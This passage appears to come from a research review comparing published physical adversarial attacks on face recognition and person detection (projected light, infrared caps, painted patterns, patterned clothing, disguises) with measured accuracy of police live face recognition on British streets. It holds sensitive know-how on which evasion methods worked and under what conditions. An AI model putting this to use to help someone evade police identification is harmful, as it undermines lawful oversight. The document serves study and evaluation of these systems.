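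Fang and colleagues report that the attack still worked with daylight from windows and with extra room lighting, but they give no success rates or light levels. They also assume that the attacker controls a lamp at the site, which a passer-by on a public street normally does not.

Exposure time also affects attacks that use projectors. Fang and colleagues describe a 2019 attack, VLA, that alternates a pattern with a second image so quickly that people see only a blend, and they list its success rate against FaceNet as above 85%. A camera with an exposure long enough to cover both images would record much the same blend that people see.

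### Relighting a face with one bulb

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, used light with no pattern. They calculated a lighting direction and strength that would lower a person's similarity score, then had a robotic arm move a bulb to reproduce it. In simulation, their one volunteer's FaceNet score against a reference photo of the same person fell from 0.71 to 0.31. With the real bulb, the score fell only to 0.59, a drop less than a third as large. The team did not set a match threshold, so the test does not show whether the volunteer would have avoided recognition.

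Random changes to the light affected the volunteer's score only slightly, which suggests that the calculated direction mattered. That direction would be hard to maintain on a street, because a walking person moves relative to every fixed lamp. Zhang and colleagues also expected relighting to work less well on faces at very low resolution.

| Study | Room light | Distance | People | Camera | Target | Physical result |
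|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, projector | Fixed, not measured | Not stated | 50 | Webcam | FaceNet, SphereFace, one commercial system | Impersonation of one fixed target 60–92%; dodging 70–100% |
| Zhou and colleagues, infrared | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | Dlib-based detection; FaceNet | No face detected in 5 seconds of video; 4 of 4 preselected targets matched |
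| Fang and colleagues, flicker | Test lamp, not measured | 18–28 cm | 3 | Phone | Three detectors and three recognition models | No face detected in 93–100% of photos |
| Zhang and colleagues, relighting | Not measured | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | FaceNet | Score fell from 0.71 to 0.59 |

### A lamplit street at night

The rooms used in these tests were probably hundreds of times dimmer than a street under midday sun, so the results overstate how well the same equipment would work there by day. At night the street is dimmer than those rooms, so a modest projector could supply most of the light on a face, as it did in the laboratory.

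Lighting and movement would still differ on a street. If the street lighting varies between 5 and 20 lux along a walk, the strength of the same source relative to that lighting varies fourfold, so a pattern adjusted for one spot would be too strong or too weak at the next. Someone walking across a fixed projector's beam at 1.4 metres per second would move out of a face-sized pattern in about a tenth of a second. The participants in the projector study made natural head movements but stayed in front of the equipment.

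Automatic exposure and gain (electronic amplification of the picture) can help either the attacker or the police. Gain brightens or darkens lit and unlit skin together, so it does not remove the contrast between them. If the camera sets its exposure for the whole dark scene, a strongly lit face may clip, meaning its brightest areas turn plain white and lose detail. This could help someone trying to avoid recognition, but it would spoil most attempts to impersonate another person. Setting the exposure for the face can avoid much of the clipping. A weak, even light might help the police by reducing noise in a dark picture.

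### Whether people would notice

An attacker who uses visible light to change how a face looks cannot easily avoid drawing attention to it, because a pattern bright enough relative to the ambient light to show strongly in the camera is also obvious to people nearby. On a dark pavement, a source that makes skin six times brighter than its surroundings would be hard to miss. In daylight, people would not notice the same source, but it would also have almost no effect on the software.

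None of these studies reports testing whether passers-by notice the attack. Zhou and colleagues judged their cap inconspicuous from its appearance. Fang and colleagues relied on earlier research into how fast a light must flicker before people stop seeing it. Liu and colleagues explained physical attacks to 30 people and asked them to choose the stealthiest of three methods from pictures. Their answers can rank the methods but can't show how many people on a street would notice a projector shining on someone's face.

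Passers-by cannot see infrared light, but it can be visible to anyone watching the video. Zhou and colleagues found that it appears as purple spots in a colour picture and that their adjustment software could detect the spots. They suggested that recognition systems could also check for these spots. A police operator might see a glowing face on the screen even if the software detects no face and sends no alert.

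## Tests with live cameras, walking people and longer distances

No published study appears to have tested a face accessory with a computed attack pattern against a street surveillance system in use. A few studies have come closer by filming people as they walk, using a commercial camera or testing in daylight. Researchers who attack person detection, which finds people in a picture without identifying them, have tested at longer distances and with high-mounted cameras.

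### Three "real-world" tests of face attacks

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 call their tests of attacks on face recognition "real-world". Each dropped some of the usual laboratory controls, but none tested conditions close to those of a street camera.

Kaznacheev and colleagues let the distance to the camera vary. Their ten participants wore a printed forehead patch and walked towards the camera while moving their heads within a 15° range. The researchers filmed 60-second videos of each person in room light and in daylight. At an ordinary pace, a minute of walking covers 84 metres, so indoors the participants must have walked slowly, stopped or repeated the approach. The paper gives no distances, so readers cannot tell how many frames showed a distant face.

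The software misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames with ArcFace, the model used to design the patch, and in 92% to 99% with FaceNet. The rates were 0.3 to 5 percentage points higher in daylight than indoors. But the paper contradicts itself about where the test took place. Its limitations section describes the test as done under "controlled indoor conditions" and lists outdoor lighting among the things still to be tested. If the daylight results were recorded outdoors, they would be rare evidence that a face attack works there.

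The patch seems to have lost little of its effect between image files and video, although the two tests measured success differently. On image files, it succeeded in 69% to 81% of cases against ArcFace and about 86% to 87% against FaceNet, and the FaceNet rate was higher still in the physical test. The researchers counted a success on image files when the wearer's similarity score fell below the match threshold. On video, they apparently counted one when somebody else in the database scored higher than the wearer, whatever the score. The physical test also didn't include a bare face or a plain patch for comparison, so some of the errors may be due to distance or movement.

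Borsukiewicz and colleagues used more people and more models but kept most of the other controls. They painted patterns on 20 volunteers and photographed them in five poses at two unstated distances, with consistent lighting and high image quality. Nobody walked past a camera in this photo session, which the researchers call a real-world experiment.

Their experiment has the controls that Kaznacheev and colleagues lacked. On average, ten models correctly matched 99.5% of pairs of photos of the same person with a bare face, 94.9% with a random painted pattern and 80.2% with the best computed pattern. The computed pattern therefore caused about 20% of comparisons to fail, and the random pattern caused about a quarter as many failures.

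The researchers had also used an AI image generator to add the same computed pattern to photographs. The models' average accuracy on those pictures was 26.2%, a failure rate of 74%. The fall from 74% to 20% with the painted volunteers is the clearest measurement of digital-to-physical loss in the three papers, although the generated pictures showed different people. The loss also depended on the model. One version of FaceNet recognised the painted volunteers in 48.7% of comparisons, while five of the ten models recognised them in more than 90%.

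Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the thresholds using bare-face photos from the same sessions, which made recognition easier than matching a street image to an old custody photo. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. The researchers suggest that Face ID has a stricter threshold and that the patterns might therefore work better in searches of very large databases. This is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal, and Face ID uses infrared and depth sensing, unlike an ordinary street camera.

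Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera without knowing how its software worked. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths while its screen showed a computed pattern. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 56% of attempts with patterns from one version of the method and 48% with those from another. Patterns from three older methods, shown the same way, succeeded in 24% to 28% of attempts. All five rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers scored the 25 patterns they made per method rather than the 125 trials.

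Leonenkova and colleagues report that a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, but they give no rates for these controls. They also do not state the distance, lighting or threshold. They tested a real product, but under conditions similar to those of a person standing at a door terminal.

| | Kaznacheev and colleagues | Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Leonenkova and colleagues |
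|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Movement | Walking towards the camera | Posed photographs | Holding a phone near the mouth |
| Distance | Changing, not stated | Two distances, not stated | Not stated |
| Light | Room light and daylight, not measured | Consistent, not measured | Not stated |
| Software | ArcFace and FaceNet | Ten models | One commercial camera |
| Threshold | Apparently none in the physical test | Set on bare-face photos from the same sessions | Not stated |
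| Digital success | 69–81% (ArcFace), 86–87% (FaceNet) | 74% | No comparable rate |
| Physical success | 63–72% (ArcFace), 92–99% (FaceNet) | 20% | 48–56% |

### Disguises in a hall, a corridor and a control gate

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, the British and Italian team of Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises with a wider range of camera positions. They started with 120 ideas from product designers, who had not computed any attack patterns, and tested 50 in the laboratory. The researchers wore the mock-ups themselves during a COVID lockdown in spring 2021. They counted an idea as successful only if it defeated every combination of camera and software they tried, and 19 did.

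From these 19, the team developed seven disguises for volunteers to wear: three patterned fabric face coverings, a pair of goggles, a pair of glasses with lights and two hats with lights. They tested the three lighted disguises both on and off, for ten conditions plus the bare face. They also simplified some designs for comfort and safety, knowing this might make them less effective.

Fourteen white volunteers then walked through three settings. In a hall with a 4-metre ceiling, the camera was high in a corner. In a corridor, it was above a door, and spotlights made the light on each face change quickly. At a mock control gate, it was directly in front of the volunteer. The team used two open-source recognition models, Facenet512 and VGG-Face.

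At the gate, both models identified everyone with a bare face and more than 70% of people in seven of the ten disguise conditions, even though the ideas behind these disguises had worked on the researchers. However, three of the ten conditions used lighted disguises that were switched off.

The systems recognized disguised people much less often in the hall and corridor, but the disguises probably did not cause all of these failures. In the hall, Facenet512 identified more than 70% of people only when they had a bare face or wore one of the hats with its lights off. In the corridor, it also passed 70% for one of the fabric coverings. VGG-Face did not exceed 70% in either place, even for bare faces, so the camera position and lighting probably caused many of the failures. This fits the earlier finding that poor images can help someone avoid recognition without any attack.

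Petrelli and colleagues chose the gate for their larger experiment because it was the hardest setting for the disguises. This was a sensible way to compare disguises, but it left out the two camera positions most like those on a street. Thirty-nine people took part in 2023: 22 white volunteers, nine brown volunteers from India and eight black volunteers from Nigeria. The team tested six open-source models in 54 configurations, then ran three newer models on the same videos in 2024.

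The table shows the share of people identified correctly, with the 2023 result first and the 2024 result second.

| Disguise | White (22 people) | Brown (9 people) | Black (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Fabric covering, lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |
| Fabric covering, blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Fabric covering, crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
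| Goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
| Hat with white lights on | 55% → 45% | 78% → 100% | 75% → 88% |

The faces, disguises and videos were the same in both years, so the change came entirely from the software. The fabric coverings lost most of their effect on white and brown volunteers, while the goggles and the lighted hat kept more of their effect in some groups. A success rate measured against a 2023 model can therefore be badly out of date a year later.

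Each figure is the best result from any configuration, chosen separately for each disguise and group. A real system has to use one configuration for everyone, so it would probably identify fewer people. In the two smaller groups, one person changes the result by 11 to 13 percentage points. Petrelli and colleagues say that the lighted hat made black volunteers easier to recognise, but in their own results for 2023, the identification rate fell from 88% to 75%, a difference of one person.

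They also report that disguise and ethnicity both had highly statistically significant effects. The p-value for disguise is too small for only 429 video clips, so the analysis presumably treated each frame as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty of the results.

The team then added 3,000 strangers' faces to the database of 39 volunteers and retested one of the best 2024 configurations. Accuracy on bare faces fell from 100% to 95% for white volunteers and did not change for the other groups. The share of volunteers identified while wearing goggles fell much further, from 50% to 24% for white volunteers, from 67% to 11% for brown volunteers and from 38% to 12% for black volunteers. With more faces in the database, a partly hidden face is more likely to resemble somebody else's. Tests with only a few possible identities may therefore underestimate how well a disguise would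 work against a long watchlist.

Everyone filmed was still in the database, so the experiment could not measure false alerts for people who are not on a watchlist. Other laboratory controls remained. The volunteers walked one at a time, and the team photographed each of them for the database on the same day. The researchers wanted to use a surveillance camera but could not connect the available system to their software, so they used a high-definition USB camera and avoided compressed video.

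Petrelli and colleagues argue that their setup was realistic because its best accuracy for bare faces was close to the 89% measured in a police test on London streets. But the two tests could have reached similar accuracy for different reasons, since the police system had to find people in a crowd and search at least 1,000 photos, while the gate experiment filmed one person at a time and searched 39.

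They also say that they could not find another study that recreated real environments and natural movement as theirs did, although Zolfi and colleagues had filmed people walking along a corridor in face masks in 2021. The corridor test is still one of the closest to real-world use of a computed face pattern, but it was also done indoors.

### Person detection at longer distances

Person detectors draw a box around each person in a picture. Attackers try to make the box disappear, usually with a pattern on clothing or a board. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), an early study of this kind, used a patch about 40 cm square. The study measured the patch's effect on a standard set of photographs, but judged its effect in live video only by eye.

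Many later patterns worked poorly at medium and long distances. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, identify two reasons. First, the distant patterns simulated during design do not look like real patterns photographed from far away, because shrinking a picture leaves out much of what a camera's lens, sensor and processing do to a small object. Second, designing a pattern for one distance can make it less effective at another. They developed a method to address both problems and report that its patterns worked in physical tests against several detectors.

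Their results suggest that distance alone does not defeat every attack, but that a pattern designed and tested at 50 cm may need a complete redesign to work at 10 metres.

*REAP* (2022), a benchmark often cited in this field, tests attacks on road signs, not people. It contains 14,651 street images with signs at different sizes, angles and light levels, and software adds the attack patterns to the signs as realistically as possible. Existing attacks failed on most of the images. Their success rates on a simpler, synthetic version were only weakly related to those on the realistic version. If the same is true of faces, a simple simulation may not even show which of two patterns would work better on a street. More encouragingly, the ranking of Borsukiewicz and colleagues' painted patterns mostly stayed the same from simulation to real faces.

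Whether an attack works can depend on the camera. Every digital camera processes the raw signal from its sensor by correcting colours, reducing noise and sharpening edges. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks designed for the processing or lens of one camera. They had a success rate above 90% on that camera but did not affect others that used the same classification software. Knowing the recognition model may therefore not be enough for an attack to work. However, the researchers made these attacks camera-specific on purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary patterns fail whenever the camera changes.

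In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing for high-mounted surveillance cameras, whereas most earlier patterns were meant for a frontal view. They simulated walking people in three dimensions, including the folds in their clothes, and reported a 74.8% success rate in physical tests against one detector.

Tests like these need people in ordinary clothes as a control. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) found that a pedestrian detector's confidence changes with a person's distance, angle and height in the scene and with the surrounding light. The detector was much less confident in some parts of a fixed camera's view, even though nobody wore an attack pattern, so a wearer who goes undetected there might have gone undetected without the pattern.

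### What applies to faces

Optics and camera processing affect images of faces as well as bodies, so designers of face patterns should also encounter the two problems that Cheng and colleagues identified. None of the face studies described here reports testing the same accessory at several measured distances beyond one metre.

Size is a major difference. At 10 metres, the example street camera from earlier would record a 40 cm patch as a square about 143 pixels wide. The 13 by 5.8 cm forehead sticker tested by Zheng and colleagues would cover about 47 by 21 pixels. The patch would have about 21 times as many pixels, and would have to be about 31 metres away to appear as narrow as the sticker at 10 metres. In resolution, a successful test of a patterned shirt at 30 metres is therefore closer to a test of a forehead sticker at 10 metres than at 30 metres.

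Person detection is also a different task from face recognition. A person detector can use the legs, head and outline when a pattern covers the chest, whereas face recognition depends on finer details. At 20 metres, hiding from a person detector may require a strong attack, while a bare face may already be hard to identify. We therefore cannot estimate success rates against face recognition simply by lowering those from person detection to allow for a smaller pattern.

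An attack on person detection could still affect face recognition if the system detects bodies first and then searches each one for a face. Many systems detect faces directly, and a patterned shirt would probably do little against them.

### Single frames and people tracked over time

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) argues that success on single frames is a poor measure of an attack on surveillance, because a system that tracks people can miss someone in one frame and find them again in the next. The review proposes five stages of testing: digital tests, laboratory tests with physical patterns, tests at different distances and with different cameras, tests over many frames, and tests with several kinds of sensor, such as visible-light and thermal cameras. It finds that most papers cover only the early stages.

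The review covers person detection and tracking and includes no experiments of its own. Two of the face studies can be used to test its argument because they report results both by frame and by person.

In the gate experiment, Petrelli and colleagues assigned each video to the person whom the software named in the most frames. With the best 2023 configuration, the software named the right person for only 242 of the 391 faces (62%) it detected in videos of bare-faced white volunteers. Yet it identified all 22 volunteers correctly, because its mistakes were spread among several other people. Counting single frames would have given a failure rate of 38%, even though the volunteers wore no disguise.

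In the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, ordinary masks often stopped recognition in single frames, but the system still identified most of the wearers, so the frame-by-frame rate greatly overstated their chance of escaping. The fabric mask with the computed pattern worked in nearly every frame and for all but one wearer, so counting frames and counting wearers led to nearly the same conclusion.

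More frames do not always help the system, either. Petrelli and colleagues analysed two frames per second, then five and ten, and accuracy did not change significantly. Because neighbouring frames are so alike, the software tends to repeat its mistakes. Under a majority vote, these can outvote the correct answer however many frames the system collects.

To make evasion last, Huang and colleagues rewarded clothing patterns that caused long, unbroken runs of missed detections. They report that the clothing also worked against a system that combines information over time. Nobody appears to have published a similar design for a face accessory, but the method shows that tracking is not a guaranteed defence.

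The argument of Dela Cruz and colleagues is therefore strongest for attacks that work in a moderate share of frames, and weaker for those that work in nearly all of them. Whether the wearer is identified also depends on how the system combines frames. In the indoor test by Kaznacheev and colleagues, ArcFace still ranked the wearer first in about a third of frames. If a single match above the threshold triggers an alert, one of those frames could be enough to identify the wearer. If the system requires seven matching frames out of ten, the wearer might escape unless the correct matches come close together. If it chooses the most frequent name, the wearer could still be identified, because the wrong matches may be spread across many people. Kaznacheev and colleagues report only frame-by-frame rates, so their results cannot show how many of the ten wearers would have escaped under any of these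 rules.

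## Measurements of police face recognition on real streets

Police cameras miss some people on their watchlists even when those people do nothing to avoid recognition. Any result from testing an attack on a street needs to be compared with this baseline miss rate. In British street tests since 2022, none of which involved an attack, the rate has ranged from 6% on the best day to 49% in the worst test.

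### Replaying five days of police video

In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory published its evaluation of Apollo 4, a live face recognition product from Corsight. The laboratory replayed video from five police operations in July and August 2022 instead of putting a Corsight system on a street. Three of the operations were on Oxford Street in London, one was at Piccadilly Circus and one was on Queen Street in Cardiff. Two cameras covered the zone of recognition. An estimated 132,000 members of the public walked towards them, along with 401 test subjects aged 12 to 76. Most of the subjects came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets under 18.

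Each subject made about ten walks, which gave 3,988 recognition opportunities in total. The watchlist contained a photo of every subject and about 180,000 police custody photos of other people. It was at least ten times as long as a list for a real operation, a length the laboratory chose so that rare false alerts would show up. At a match threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89.3%.

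| Match threshold | TPIR | FPIR, 180,000 photos | Expected FPIR, 18,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 2.93% | about 1 in 340 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | below 1 in 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 would recover fewer than half of the missed walks. With 18,000 photos on the list and 35,000 people passing a camera in a day, it would also raise the expected number of false alerts from about 6 to about 42. At threshold 45, with the full list, the software returned a false match on 5% of walks by Black women and on none by White women. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch disguised or badly lit faces therefore exposes some groups to many more false alerts than others.

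Even at threshold 40, the software missed 4.6% of walks. In these cases it found no usable face or gave the right photo a very low score, so no threshold in normal use would have produced a match.

### One score for a whole walk

Corsight's software groups consecutive frames of one person into an "appearance" and keeps only the best match from it. If a woman's face scores 31, 44, 58 and 49 against her own photo in four frames, the software keeps the 58. At a threshold of 55, the appearance counts as a recognition, although three of the four frames fell short. To evade such a system, a person would have to keep the score below the threshold in every frame from both cameras.

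The same rule could work against the police. If a stranger's photo scored 60 in a single frame, the software would keep that photo and drop the woman's. Without an attack, this almost never happened. When the laboratory took the subjects' own photos off the list, only 7 of the 3,988 walks produced an alert at threshold 55. With the photos on the list, the software missed roughly 430 walks at that threshold, so at least 98% of those misses probably produced no alert under any name. But in laboratory tests with a fixed set of people and no threshold, every miss produces a wrong name.

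The laboratory expects the TPIR to stay at about 89% with a shorter list. That is reasonable for bare faces but may not hold for partly hidden ones. In the control-gate experiment, adding 3,000 strangers to the database more than halved the identification rate for people in goggles.

### Same video, different software

The laboratory had already used the recordings for Mansfield (2023), *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, which tested NeoFace V4. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using this software, made by the Japanese company NEC, at the time. NeoFace V4 also reached a TPIR of 89% at its default threshold of 0.60, with 178,000 custody photos on the list. Earlier versions had averaged about 72% over four police operations, with lists of only 2,000 to 4,000 photos.

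The two products have the same average but did well on different days.

| Day in 2022 | Subjects | Walks | Passers-by per minute | TPIR, Corsight | TPIR, NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 71 | 706 | 57 | 84.2% | 90% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street | 60 | 600 | 73 | 91.0% | 91% |
| 16 July, Oxford Street | 89 | 890 | 79 | 85.4% | 83% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 136 | 1,350 | 67 | 93.3% | 89% |
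| 13 August, Cardiff | 45 | 442 | 26 | 91.2% | 94% |

Corsight's miss rate was more than twice as high on its worst day as on its best, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). Differences in who attended may explain part of the gap, because more Black subjects came on 28 July than on the other days, and the software recognised Black subjects slightly more often. But the averages for Black and White subjects differed by only 3.2 percentage points, while the best and worst days differed by 9.1, so ethnicity alone cannot explain most of the gap.

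Crowding also lowered the TPIR of NEC's software, from 91% when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera to 85% when there were more. People in front hide those behind them, and shorter people are hidden most. On 16 July, the busiest day, the software recognised subjects taller than 170 cm on 91% of their walks, but shorter subjects on only 77%. All the police cadets attended that day, which probably helps to explain why the youngest group had the lowest TPIR.

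On 7 July, Corsight's software had its worst result, while NEC's had an average one. The day was fairly quiet, so crowding cannot explain the difference. The faces, light and camera angles were identical for both products, so something in the pictures must have caused problems for Corsight's software but not for NEC's. The baseline miss rate therefore depends on the software and the day as well as the street. An attack study that borrows this rate from another system could start with a baseline that is wrong by several percentage points.

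Some people were also evidently much harder to recognise than others, whether because of their faces, hats, height or the day they came. If every walk had a 10.7% risk of a miss, the subjects' recognition rates over ten walks would have had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The standard error that the National Physical Laboratory reports for Corsight implies that it was about 18 points. Ten walks by one person are therefore not ten independent trials, and a test of an accessory on three or four wearers could easily include someone the system often misses anyway.

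### Faces that never reach the comparison

Before NEC's software compares a face with the watchlist, it checks that the face is large, frontal and clear enough. Mansfield found that the settings for these checks affect accuracy, though less than the match threshold did over the ranges tested. Relaxing two of the settings slightly for the London video, with the threshold still at 0.60, raised the overall TPIR from 85% to 89%. The FPIR also rose, from 0.25% to 0.30%, because some of the extra faces let through were poor pictures that were more likely to match the wrong person. Relaxing the settings further would have given the computers more faces than they could process in real time.

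In Cardiff, the cameras malfunctioned when the temperature reached 33 °C, and the police switched to a single replacement camera without adjusting the settings as usual. Faces in the new video were smaller and less frontal, and the software recognised significantly fewer people. Accuracy returned to its level before the breakdown when the laboratory reran the video with settings that allowed for such faces, but a live operation could not have been rerun.

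In London, NEC's software ignored any face with fewer than 60 pixels between the eyes, and in Cardiff the minimum was 40. The street camera in the earlier example would reach 60 pixels only when a person was within about 4 metres. A volunteer's face in the FaceAdv sticker tests, 70 cm from a webcam, would have had roughly 70 to 90. The faces that the London system accepted were therefore much closer in pixel size to the laboratory faces than the distances in metres suggest, and the loss of fine detail with distance may protect such a system from attacks less than the 10-metre example implied. Streets still differ from laboratories in light, camera height, movement and people blocking the view.

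### The same people in still photographs

The 2023 study also included a test without crowds. Besides filming the subjects, the team photographed them indoors and outdoors with cameras and phones, and asked them to take selfies in any pose they liked. NEC's software then compared about 4,000 of these pictures with more than 178,000 custody-style photos and ranked the right person first every time.

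Those searches had no match threshold, which makes 100% easier to reach. But Mansfield also reports that with a threshold of 0.66, all but 5 of the 1,143 phone pictures imitating an officer's snapshot would still have been matched to the right person. In the street video, the same software with the same reference photos recognised only 79% of walks, even at the more lenient threshold of 0.64.

The street cameras missed subjects because of blocked views, movement, angle, small faces and perhaps compression, not because the faces themselves were harder to recognise than in the photographs. The photographers had an advantage, since they generally took another picture if the first was blurred or the subject's eyes were shut. Even so, the five phone pictures with low scores had lighting problems. Reflections in glasses hid parts of the eyes in four, and the angle of the sun left dark shadows in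 the eye sockets in the fifth.

Most physical attack studies have taken their pictures under conditions like those of the photographs. Their recognition rate for bare faces is near 100%, and they attribute any fall from that rate to the attack. On the street, the bare-face rate for the same people is about 89%.

### What the 2022 recordings leave out

All five days were bright and sunny, and neither evaluation includes rain, dusk, street lighting or low winter sun. Mansfield notes that the weather varied too little to analyse its effects. Bright weather allows short exposures, which reduce blur, but it also meant that several subjects and many passers-by wore sunhats and sunglasses.

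The reference photos were unusually good. The team took them in the style of custody photos, without glasses and on the same day as the walks. A real watchlist photo may be years old, and watchlists also include pictures of missing people that their families supply. The study could not measure how much accuracy falls as a photo ages.

The organisers also asked the subjects to cooperate by walking through the zone of recognition, not bunching into one large group and not looking down at a phone as they approached the camera. The subjects did not need to look at the camera, and they could walk in pairs and talk. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that some people in a real crowd hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, but its evaluation focused on faces that the system processed. The test therefore did not cover people who look at the pavement or wear a computed pattern.

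These choices all raise the measured TPIR. At least one feature of the test lowers it. The police had saved the footage as compressed video with visible flaws, whereas a live system can use the uncompressed picture. The size of this loss is unknown, but it would have to be large to cancel the effects of sunshine, same-day photos and cooperative walkers. The 89% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for ordinary wanted people over a whole year.

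### Half the people missed in Chelmsford

A live test in Essex produced a much lower figure. Essex Police, who use Corsight's software, commissioned both the laboratory's evaluation and this separate study by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at threshold 55. Wrong identifications were extremely rare.

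The gap between 50.7% and 89.3% is too large to be due to chance. Even if only half of the actors were on the watchlist and each walked past once, sampling error would move the Chelmsford figure by only about 10 percentage points either way. The cause must be the conditions, the equipment, the reference photos, the software version or the way the researchers counted.

The season is one plausible explanation for the difference between the two tests' results. Biometric Update dates the Cambridge research to January to June 2025. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the Essex operations, places the accuracy test between December 2024 and "31/03/2024", evidently a slip for March 2025. If those dates are right, the actors walked in winter or early spring, under lower and weaker light than the London crowds had in July. Jennings also lists ambient light and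 shadows among the things that affect how well the software reads a face. The dates do not prove that winter light caused the difference, because the two tests differed in many other ways.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) also reports that both studies found environmental conditions had an effect. The force paused its operations after receiving the Cambridge results, which showed that the software recognised Black people significantly more often than other groups. It later decided to resume at a threshold of 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised that a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile.

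Both of Taylor's figures come from the laboratory's analysis and may not apply well to Essex. The increase of 0.23 percentage points in false alerts fits the results for a list of 180,000 photos. The lists that Essex Police publish usually have about 2,300, so the added false alerts would be almost 80 times rarer. The gain of 1.7% is for a system that already recognises about nine people in ten. If the system recognises only half, more of the missed faces may score just below the threshold, and lowering the threshold could recover a larger share. The Cambridge researchers did suggest a threshold below 55.

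The Chelmsford figure matters more for judging dodging attacks than any laboratory result. A system that misses 11% of wanted people is a serious obstacle, so an accessory that defeats it would matter. But if the miss rate is 49%, a wanted person who walks past once with a bare face already has almost an even chance of going undetected.

### Why arrest figures do not settle the matter

Most of the data that police forces publish about live face recognition are counts of alerts. On one day reported by Essex Police, the system scanned 22,951 faces against a watchlist of 2,315 photos and produced 16 alerts, all correct. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. A system with the true positive identification rate (TPIR) measured in the laboratory would be expected to produce 16 correct alerts if 18 people on the watchlist had walked past. At the TPIR measured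 in Chelmsford, it would take 32 people.

The published totals for faces scanned disagree. Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces seen in 76 operations, with 350 correct alerts and 4 false ones. The force's web page gives the same number of operations and false alerts but "more than 108,000 faces scanned". The larger total fits the daily figures much better, since single operations often recorded more than 20,000 faces. With either total, these figures describe false alerts, not misses. Measuring misses requires sending known people past the camera and keeping a separate record of their walks, as the laboratory and the Cambridge researchers did.

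A person who evades face recognition triggers no alert, so a police force could run hundreds of operations without its data showing whether anyone had used a patterned accessory to avoid being recognised.

### Darkness and long range

The best-known comparison of face recognition in daylight and darkness ran from October 2006 to January 2007, when Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office tested systems at Mainz central station with about 200 commuters who had agreed to be on the watchlist. The systems recognised around 60% of them in daylight but only 10% to 20% in darkness. The software predated the neural networks that all current products use, and cameras have become much more sensitive, so neither rate is a reliable guide to how a system bought today would perform. But cameras still have to trade noise against blur in dark scenes, which is what caused the gap.

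A later German trial tested whether three systems could identify volunteers inside Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The interior ministry announced an average hit rate above 80% and a false alert rate below 0.1%. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the 80% figure depended on combining the results of all three systems, which few operators would install together. The station was also lit, so the trial did little to change what the Mainz result implies for a dark street.

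The best miss rates in NIST's indoor Face in Video Evaluation have fallen so much since 2015 that recognition at night has very likely improved too. The British street evaluations cannot show by how much, because they included no tests at night. Pavements lit by streetlamps remain the most important condition without a good modern measurement.

Since 2022, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has funded a programme called BRIAR to identify people from hundreds of metres away and from raised positions such as drones. Turbulence in the air distorts the face at such distances, so the programme's systems also use body shape and gait, which patterned glasses do not change. If police cameras ever use the same combination, an attack on the face alone would remove only part of the evidence. For now, the street systems in the British tests compare faces at distances short enough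 for good detail.

### From vans to lampposts

The recordings from 2022 may soon be out of date in another respect, because London's police are moving cameras from vans to lampposts and similar fixtures. In October 2025, the Metropolitan Police began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras mounted this way at both ends of North End, a pedestrian shopping street. According to IET, the British engineering institution, this was the force's first use of live face recognition without a van. Staff watched the video remotely, and the cameras ran only when officers were on the street to respond.

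By March 2026, the Metropolitan Police had carried out 24 operations and made 173 arrests, according to its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. More than 470,000 people had walked past the cameras, with one false alert. The force called the technology's accuracy "exceptional" in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The single false alert supports that description for people who are not on the list, but the arrests cannot show how many listed people the cameras missed, for the same reason as in Essex.

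The pilot ran through the darkest half of the year, when the sun in London sets before 4 p.m. for several weeks. If any operations continued after sunset, having a few dozen test subjects walk past the cameras in daylight and after dark would have provided the comparison missing from the summer recordings.

Police can mount a camera higher on a lamppost than on a van. The extra height gives a better view over a crowd and might have reduced the misses among short people on Oxford Street. However, the camera also points down more steeply at people close by, so hats and brows hide more of their faces. Aiming a narrower lens farther along the street would reduce this problem, but more people could then walk around the strip of pavement it covers.

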